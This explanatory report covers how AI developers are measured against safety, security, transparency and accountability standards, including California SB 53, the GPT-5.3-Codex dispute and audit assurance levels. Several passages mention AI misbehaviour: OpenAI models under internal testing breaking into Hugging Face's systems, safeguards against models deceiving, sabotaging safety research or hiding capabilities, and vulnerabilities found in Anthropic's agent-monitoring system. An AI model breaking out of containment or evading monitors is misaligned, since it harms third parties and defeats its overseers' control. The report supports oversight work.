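# Assessing AI Developers Against Standards of Safety, Security, Transparency and Accountability

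## What the four standards cover and what compliance means

A few companies train the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These companies are called AI developers or AI labs, and their most capable models are called frontier models. Governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves have written rules for this work through laws, official guidance, technical norms, public pledges and in-house policies. Assessing a developer's governance means comparing its conduct with those rules. In this report, a "standard" is any stated rule that a developer can be measured against, and the standards fall into four categories: safety, security, transparency and accountability.

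### The four categories

Official definitions mostly describe AI systems rather than the companies that make them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A company can't be safe in that sense, but it can test its models, add safeguards and hold back a release, so a standard for developers has to concern those acts. A careful company may still release a model that hurts somebody, and years without an accident don't prove that a company is careful.

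Safety, for a developer, means preventing harm that its model causes or helps others cause. For example, leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which include red-teaming major new models before releasing them to the public. Staff and outside experts deliberately probe a model for the damage it could do, including whether it could help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons or copy itself.

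Security means keeping people from taking or tampering with models and systems, and keeping the models within the systems they are authorised to use. One duty is to give access to model weights only to staff whose jobs require it. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

Transparency means giving the public, users and authorities true, timely and sufficient information. The companies promised to publish a report with every significant new release, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. But a company may leave out findings on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible, so safety can limit what transparency requires.

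Accountability means that identifiable people answer for decisions, that others can challenge those decisions, and that consequences follow. The White House list has no heading for it. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a duty to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that a company can respond to an inquiry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives an example that is easier to test, in which a platform designates an owner for a high-risk system and documents who can approve releases. Applied to a developer, this means naming in writing the person who can approve a model's release and recording each approval.

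### Where the categories meet

People confuse safety with security more than any other pair, and the official texts draw the line between them inconsistently. The White House commitments put tests of a model's hacking ability under "Safety", and prizes for outsiders who report unsafe behaviour under "Security". The accompanying fact sheet, archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls the main text's red-teaming "security testing" but lists it under a heading about safe products. Stanford HAI counts protection against misuse as part of security, and its example of safety is an industrial control system that engineers have put through penetration testing, which most people would call a security check.

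Assessors can separate safety from security more reliably by looking at what went wrong than by relying on headings, which put the same duty in different categories for different companies. If a user asks a model for malware and gets it, the developer has a safety problem, even though the eventual victim suffers a security breach, because the user needed only the access the developer had given. If a thief copies the weights, an employee corrupts the training data, or a model reaches a computer it had no permission to use, the developer has a security problem, because someone or something crossed a boundary the developer was supposed to enforce. One event can involve both. If a thief steals the weights and uses them to write malware, the theft is a security failure, and the lack of any safeguard in the model itself may be a separate safety failure. These deserve two findings because they concern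 different duties.

NIST treats transparency and accountability as a single characteristic and adds that accountability presupposes transparency. This is true, since nobody can contest a decision they have never heard of, but a developer can be transparent without being accountable. For example, a developer might announce that it skipped a test its own policy required, when no board, regulator, court or customer can demand an explanation or impose consequences.

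Transparency and accountability can be hard to separate. The OECD principles include, under transparency, information that enables people harmed by an AI system to challenge its output. Giving those people a hearing and a remedy is a matter of accountability. The OECD has also changed what it puts under accountability, moving its text on traceability and risk management there in 2024. A duty can be classed as transparency if handing over the information completes it, and as accountability if a person must still justify a decision or put something right.

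### Where the grouping comes from

The four categories come from several sources. The OECD's member governments adopted its principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse the updated version, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. NIST published its framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The White House commitments followed in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed up. These texts cover some of the same topics but group them differently.

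| Text | Safety | Security | Transparency | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | One principle with security and robustness | One principle with safety and robustness | One principle with explainability | A principle of its own |
| NIST framework | A characteristic of its own | Paired with resilience | Paired with accountability | Paired with transparency |
| White House commitments | A heading of its own | A heading of its own | Under "Trust" | No heading |
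| Stanford HAI index | Among risk controls | Among risk controls | Among core properties, with auditability | In a governance layer, with liability |

The gap in the White House row had practical consequences. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the pledges a first step and wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow.

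The four terms appear together in *Navigating AI Compliance Part 1* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The report introduces its case studies from other industries as failures to comply with "safety, security, transparency, and accountability standards". It classifies these failures by how they arose, as institutional, procedural or performance failures, rather than by the four standards. The sequel, *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2025), recommends "safety, security, privacy, transparency, and anti-bias measures", a list that omits accountability and adds privacy and anti-bias.

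The four categories are a convenience, and they leave things out. Stanford HAI tracks fourteen dimensions of responsible AI, including privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability. A developer could do well in all four categories while its model discriminates against job applicants, so an assessor interested in discrimination has to check for it separately.

### What counts as a compliance failure

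Tkeshelashvili and Saade identify five sources of rules for AI companies. Laws and regulations are legally binding. Guidance is non-binding advice, usually from a government body, such as the NIST framework. Norms come mostly from international organisations. Governments that adhere to the OECD principles, for example, make a political commitment but not a legal one. Technical standards come from specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the number of AI-related standards rose from 14 in 2020 to 117 by June 2024. Company policies are rules a developer writes for itself. They are often confidential, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is published. Tkeshelashvili and Saade also include voluntary pledges, such as those made at the White House, in this category.

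Standards and frameworks without legal force still influence what organisations do. Stanford HAI reports survey results for 2025 in which 60% of respondents named the EU's data protection regulation as an influence on their responsible-AI practice, while 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. The respondents were organisations in general rather than frontier developers, so the figures show only that voluntary texts influence businesses broadly.

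Tkeshelashvili and Saade define a compliance failure as a failure to align with any existing laws, government guidance, globally accepted norms, standards, voluntary commitments, or company policies, whether public or confidential. The definition covers everything from small oversights to severe violations. They made it broad because the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law to point to. But "align with" is a loose test, and some of these texts are too general to show that a developer has failed it. For example, two assessors would struggle to agree on whether a developer had broken the OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. Confidential policies may be precise, but outsiders cannot see them to check compliance.

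A requirement is one testable duty taken from a standard. It specifies who must do what, by when, and what would show that they did it. Compliance means meeting the requirements that apply. A compliance failure occurs when a developer does not meet a requirement that applied to it, whether or not harm follows. For example, a company that promised a safety report on the day of release and published it three weeks late has failed to comply, even if nobody was worse off. Harm can also occur without a compliance failure, so an accident is a reason to look for a breach but does not prove one. Tkeshelashvili and Saade warn in their second report against confusing unintended consequences with compliance failure.

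### Three separate questions

People who argue over whether a developer "complies" are often answering different questions: whether the standard is adequate, meaning that meeting it would keep the risk acceptably low; whether the developer meets it; or whether anyone has shown that the developer meets it.

The White House commitment on model weights requires a company to limit access and run a robust programme for detecting insider threats, "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The benchmark is therefore the company's own existing practice. A developer could match it by giving only the relevant engineers access to its weights and monitoring them with the tools that guard its other secrets, even if those tools would catch an impulsive employee copying files to a personal drive but miss a patient one working for a foreign intelligence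 service. It could also match the benchmark without publishing anything about the arrangement.

The standard is inadequate against that intelligence service. The developer probably meets it, though the meaning of "robust" is debatable. The developer has shown outsiders no proof, because the commitment doesn't require it to publish any. Reporting only that the developer "complies with its security commitments" omits both the inadequacy of the standard and the lack of public proof.

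The company-relative benchmark can even favor the developer whose weights are easier to steal. If a second developer protects its trade secrets extremely well and its weights slightly less well, a strict reading of the commitment puts it in breach, although its weights may be much harder to steal than the first developer's.

The last of the three questions is close to what quality management calls validation. NIST quotes ISO's definition, which is confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence" that the requirements for a specific use have been fulfilled. NIST applies this definition to AI systems, but it is easily extended to companies. Under it, a developer's assurance that it has met a requirement doesn't count as validation without evidence. But a lack of evidence doesn't show that the developer has breached the requirement. An outside assessor will therefore often have to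 write "not shown" rather than "not met", especially on security, where a developer has good reasons to keep details private. Validation also takes the requirement as given, so even perfect evidence that a developer meets a standard doesn't show that the standard is adequate.

### Why compliance stands in for good governance

The public wants to know whether a developer handles dangerous technology well, but nobody can observe that directly. Counting the harm each company has caused is a poor substitute, because the worst harms that safety standards address are rare or have never happened. A clean record may therefore reflect good management or good luck, and people can't tell which until serious harm has occurred. Incident counts also depend on who reports incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, relies on submissions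 and human editors, and Stanford HAI notes that the archive's coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible events.

An assessor with enough access can check a company's conduct before anyone gets hurt, including whether it tested a model before release, restricted access to the weights or named someone to approve the launch. Tkeshelashvili and Saade recommend safety and risk assessments at several stages of a system's life on similar grounds, because an assessment can find a possible harm before it occurs. Compliance is a proxy for good governance in the sense that it is the part people can inspect in time to act on what they find.

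The main weakness of the proxy is that a weak standard is easy to meet. A developer can satisfy a rule that it must "have a safety policy" in an afternoon. Stanford HAI reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, while the incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The spread of policies is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that harm is going down. The rise in incidents does not show that the policies failed, because far more people were using AI, the press was watching more closely, and the businesses in the survey are not necessarily the ones behind the incidents.

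The weakness gets worse where developers write their own standards, as they do with company policies. A developer that sets itself twenty demanding requirements and misses two has two compliance failures, while a competitor that promised almost nothing has none. An assessor who only counts breaches will rank the competitor first and give every developer a reason to promise less next time. Judging whether each standard is adequate before checking whether the developer met it reduces this incentive. The assessor then also has to decide how much protection is enough, which a compliance check cannot determine.

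## Deciding which requirements apply to a developer

A compliance check begins with a list of what the developer had to do. To draw it up, an assessor identifies the company and the date of the conduct, lists the texts that were binding on the company on that date, splits each text into testable requirements, and assigns each requirement to safety, security, transparency or accountability. OpenAI and its critics have disagreed over the second and third steps, specifically which document applies and what its wording requires.

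### Fixing the developer and the date

An assessor has to know which legal entity trained the model, which one released it and which one made the promise being assessed, because the name on a product doesn't show which company an assessment concerns. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

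Requirements can also depend on size. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has two tiers of duties, both defined in the text that AGORA archives as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

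SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up with revenue of $100 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 therefore doesn't take on the heavier duties until 2027. Revenue is usually easier to establish than computing power, which developers often don't disclose. The law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

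The relevant date is the date of the conduct, which for many duties is the day of release. SB 53 requires a report when a developer "deploys" a new frontier model, meaning makes it available to third parties. Giving outside testers access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. Other duties follow their own schedules, such as the yearly review of the developer's safety framework.

### The texts and their legal force

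SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than California's.

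The newest text on the list is a White House accord on "super intelligence", which the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls".

| Text | Covers | Main requirements | From when | Legal force |
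|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Release reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | 1 January 2026 | Law |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to SB 53, with some stronger duties | 1 January 2027 | Law |
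| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to SB 53, with some stronger duties | Passed by August 2026 | Law once its duties begin |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a training-data summary; for systemic risk, also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 for new models; the European Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026 | Law |
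| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Detailed measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security | July 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies that signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks can't be kept below them | May 2024, with frameworks due by February 2025 | Voluntary |
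| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | "Robust internal controls" | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
| The developer's own safety framework | The developer | Whatever it promises | The date of each version | Voluntary by itself; binding on large frontier developers under SB 53 |

The list of applicable requirements differs by developer. Meta declined to sign the EU Code in July 2025, so an assessor can't hold Meta to the Code, although the AI Act still applies to the company. The list also differs by date. For a model that OpenAI released in February 2026, it would contain SB 53, the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's own framework, plus the AI Act and the Code if OpenAI offered the model in Europe. It would not contain the New York and Illinois laws or the White House accord.

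The last row of the table matters most in practice. A company policy is ordinarily voluntary, but SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework and makes failure to do so punishable. Other laws can also give a voluntary promise legal consequences. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law and alleges that the company's public assurances about its safeguards were misleading. "Voluntary" in the table therefore means that a company was free not to make the promise, though breaking it can still carry legal risk.

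A law may apply to a developer and still not cover the event in question. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web, relaying a report by Politico, wrote that the incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules then in force. That is plausible for two of the duties in SB 53. No release report was due, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The duty to report critical safety incidents may not have applied either, because most of the law's definition of such an incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. But SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to cover risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and requires the developer to follow that framework. An assessor would therefore be wrong to conclude from the press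 report that SB 53 imposed no duties on internal testing.

Laws change as well. OpenAI responded to the July incident by asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. CBS News reported that by early October Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills designed to strengthen safeguards on AI systems. An assessor of a later release has to check whether such bills changed SB 53, and apply the original wording to anything that happened earlier in 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, so the assessor also has to check the federal position each time.

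### Splitting a text into requirements

One clause of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. These are four separate duties, and a developer can meet some while failing others. For example, it could publish an excellent framework and then not follow it. The table below breaks this clause and some nearby clauses into individual requirements, and gives each one a time and the evidence that would show the developer met it.

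| What a large frontier developer must do | When | What would show it | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework covering ten listed topics | Continuously, with a review at least once a year | The document on its website | Transparency |
| Apply the safeguards its framework demands for a dangerous capability | At the point the framework specifies | Test results and a record of the safeguards in place | Safety |
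| Follow its own practices for protecting unreleased model weights | Continuously | Access records, or the findings of an outside checker | Security |
| Summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | At or before release | The system card | Transparency |
| Let staff who handle serious risks report concerns anonymously, and update them monthly | Continuously | The written procedure and a log of replies | Accountability |

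A developer's duty to comply with its framework falls under the same category as the promise being assessed, so breaking a promise about model weights is a security failure and breaking one about dangerous capabilities is a safety failure. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. This prohibition is a transparency requirement, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that broke its framework but made an exempt statement denying it would therefore have one failure instead of two.

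Some requirements are too vague to test. Phrases such as "robust internal controls" and the OECD's "unreasonable" safety risks don't specify what a company must do or by when. It is better to list such a promise as untestable than to invent a test and report the result as the company's failure. Several texts also contain the same duty. SB 53 and the Seoul commitments, for example, both require a published framework. If a developer covered by both hasn't published one, the assessor should record that it broke both standards but count one failure. Otherwise, companies that sign more pledges will look worse for the same conduct.

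### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over SB 53 shows how much can depend on a few words in a company policy. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how dangerous they could be in several fields. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as "High" in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking.

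Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides for *Fortune* in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project said the framework requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber risk. These are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

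OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

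The first two steps of the procedure are straightforward here. OpenAI was well above the revenue threshold, SB 53 had been in force for five weeks, and according to Nolan, neither side disputed that the Preparedness Framework was binding. They disagreed about what would trigger the requirement.

| Reading of the framework | What triggers the safeguards | Was the trigger present? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
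| Midas Project | High cyber risk | Yes, by OpenAI's own classification | Not met, if the safeguards were absent |
| OpenAI, accepting its tests | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | No | The requirement didn't apply |
| OpenAI, doubting its tests | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Unknown | Not shown |

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, somebody still has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy (the third row). OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to want more than the company's own opinion, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex met the threshold for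 long-range autonomy, which nobody had defined precisely.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. In OpenAI's favor, the company stated its interpretation openly on the day of release, before anyone accused it of anything, so the argument wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. But OpenAI wrote the clarification when it already had a model to launch and an interest in the answer, so the clarification is weak evidence of what the earlier wording meant. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release, and this criticism holds whichever reading of the wording is better.

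The clarification may also have been a change of policy. If the framework originally required the safeguards for every model with High cyber risk, adding a second condition was a material modification, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days. An assessor should test that as a separate requirement, under transparency. For the safety requirement itself, the assessor should record "disputed", give the verdict on each reading, and quote the exact words on which the readings differ. Choosing one reading without saying so would present an interpretation of the framework's wording as a fact about OpenAI's conduct.

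No authority has resolved the matter. In February the California Attorney General's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. The office's later public steps concerned other events. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. The notice refers to the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity incidents and risks, but not to SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

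California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's title page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which resembles the Midas Project's charge, but it focuses mainly on the July attack. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). When IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) described the case, no court had ruled on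 whether OpenAI broke California law.

The Attorney General's silence on GPT-5.3-Codex does not mean that its developer complied with SB 53. Only that office can sue for penalties under the law, and prosecutors drop or postpone cases for many reasons unrelated to compliance.

The assessor has to establish the dates of the company's documents as carefully as those of its models, as a second round of accusations shows. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that these omissions were further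 violations.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. That leaves open which document SB 53 makes binding. If the May framework is binding, the missing tiers are a failure that is fairly simple to test for, without the problems of wording in the February case. None of this affects GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI released it before promising to assign tiers.

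### When a developer changes its own standard

Developers have also removed promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. That could be true, but the change also means that the promise no longer applies under close competition, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

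Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The review panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several panel members are prominent critics of the industry, so their judgment that the changes undermined safety frameworks deserves some caution. But anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy to check whether a sentence has been removed.

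An assessor should judge conduct against the version of the developer's policy in force at the time. Suppose a developer promises to pause at a certain threshold, passes it on 10 February without pausing, and deletes the promise on 24 February. An assessor who downloads the current policy in March will find no breach. The same mistake can unfairly count against a developer that strengthens its policy. If it adds a testing requirement in June, it didn't break that requirement by releasing an untested model in May. The assessor therefore needs dated copies of every version, saved independently if possible, because a developer can replace the document on its website.

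Assessing a developer only against the version of its framework in force at the time would let it delete any promise shortly before breaking it. An assessment should therefore record each change separately, with the old and new wording, the dates, the company's justification, and any release or test result that came soon after and would have triggered the old rule. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to publish a justification for material changes. It doesn't prohibit them from weakening their frameworks, so a weaker version can comply fully with the law and still leave the public with less protection. This is a finding about the adequacy of the standard, as defined in the first section.

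A promise that a company deletes from its own policy may also appear in another document. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. A signatory that removes its commitment to pause from its own policy has not withdrawn from that pledge. The pledge is voluntary, and the company can still argue about where its thresholds lie, but an assessor should keep the requirement on the list until the company publicly renounces it.

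### Whether the method rewards vague policies

Counting breaches of a company's own policy favours developers that promise little or write vaguely. OpenAI ran into trouble over GPT-5.3-Codex because it had named particular safeguards for a particular level of risk. If it had promised only "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to test. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of SB 53 to *Fortune*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

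Singer and colleagues make a serious case for giving companies this freedom. They argue that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, that rules written too early may entrench measures that don't work, and that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant when they defend leaving decisions to companies, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The argument holds only if the policies are precise enough for a government to verify, and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has a strong incentive to keep them vague.

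Assessing developers only against their own promises can favor those that promise less. The usual reply is to hold every developer to a common external minimum as well. Suppose that minimum has ten requirements. One developer meets all ten but breaks one of five further promises in its own policy. A second meets six of the ten and has made no further promises. If the assessor counts only broken promises, the first developer has one failure and the second has none. If the assessor also counts unmet minimum requirements, the first still has one failure and the second has four. The assessor can report the two kinds of failure separately, so that readers see which developer fell short of the common minimum and which fell short of its own higher standard.

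This approach works only as well as the minimum it relies on. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. A developer could address all ten and still set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them. According to Singer and colleagues, the level of detail in these frameworks is among the choices California makes as it implements the law. Until regulators decide on that level, an assessor who wants a minimum level of protection has to take it from another source, such as the EU Code, and justify that choice to developers that never signed the Code.

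A rule for ambiguous wording would also help. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, because that party could have written it clearly. SB 53 doesn't require company frameworks to be read this way, but an assessor can adopt the rule for scoring if they announce it in advance and apply it to every developer. Vague drafting would then give a company less protection, and OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against the company.

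## Collecting evidence and grading its reliability

After listing the requirements, the assessor has to find out whether the developer met each one. Most of the facts are inside the company, and outsiders learn them from sources ranging from a spokesperson's assurance to an inspector's findings. These sources differ in what they can prove, so the assessor should record which source supports each conclusion.

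### What each source can prove

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The table ranks six sources of evidence on whether it did so, from weakest to strongest.

| Source | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | That the company claims to have tested the model | Whether it did |
| Published document, such as a system card | Which tests the company claims to have run, and the results it chose to report | Whether the results are correct and complete |
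| Answer to an assessor's survey | The company's position on a question it might have preferred to avoid | Whether the answer is true |
| Outside test with limited access | What the model did when outsiders tried it | Whether the company ran its own tests, and what outsiders with more access would have found |
| Independent audit with internal access | Whether records, interviews and repeated tests match the company's account | Anything outside the sample, or deliberately hidden |
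| Regulator's inspection | The same, plus records the company would have refused to hand over | Whatever the inspectors lack the expertise to look for |

The first three sources all rely on the company's word. A published document is better evidence than a bare statement because it contains details that employees, customers and rivals can contradict. A survey answer ranks slightly higher because the assessor picks the questions and can see when the company skips an awkward one. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard of developers, uses a survey partly for this reason. But the difference is small, and a detailed system card is better evidence than a one-word answer to a good question.

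The order of reliability can change with the requirement. If a company is required to publish a framework, the framework on its website is sufficient proof, and an inspection would add nothing. A company's statement is also much better evidence against the company than for it. For example, OpenAI's admission that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" was credible without an audit.

Outside tests are limited by what the developer lets the testers use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. Even privileged access can be insufficient. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, grew out of a team that examined GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's caveat that it could not reliably judge the released model's risks without testing the final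 version and doing its own fine-tuning.

Internal access can reveal problems that a company's documents don't mention. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and had found several new vulnerabilities.

A regulator's inspection ranks highest because the company can't choose the inspector and, where the law gives the regulator enough power, can't refuse to answer. But Brundage and colleagues point out that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, so an inspection by generalists could find less than a good private audit.

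Leaks and incidents don't fit in this ranking. They are often the best evidence of a failure, because the company didn't choose what became public, but outsiders can learn little from them about ordinary practice. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the breach proved that the containment around one test had failed, but not how often such containment fails. The same safeguards may have worked in many other tests, or failed in some without anyone noticing. Leaked memos are limited in a similar way, since even a genuine memo may record a view that the company rejected.

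### Four levels of assurance

Audits with internal access vary so much that "independently audited" means little by itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Typical access | Time and rough cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
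| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals, plus safety documents, decision records, past incidents and staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
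| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness, but they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors at the two higher levels check that assumption.

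In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an AAL-1 auditor could have run separate tests of how long the model could work independently. An AAL-2 auditor could also have repeated OpenAI's tests and read the internal record of the decision to see when the company settled on its reading of the framework. Neither could have determined whether the model had "long-range autonomy" without a precise threshold for it.

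Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best, and guessed that auditors might manage AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several contributors have an interest in more auditing because they work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, but the group is frank about what each level would miss.

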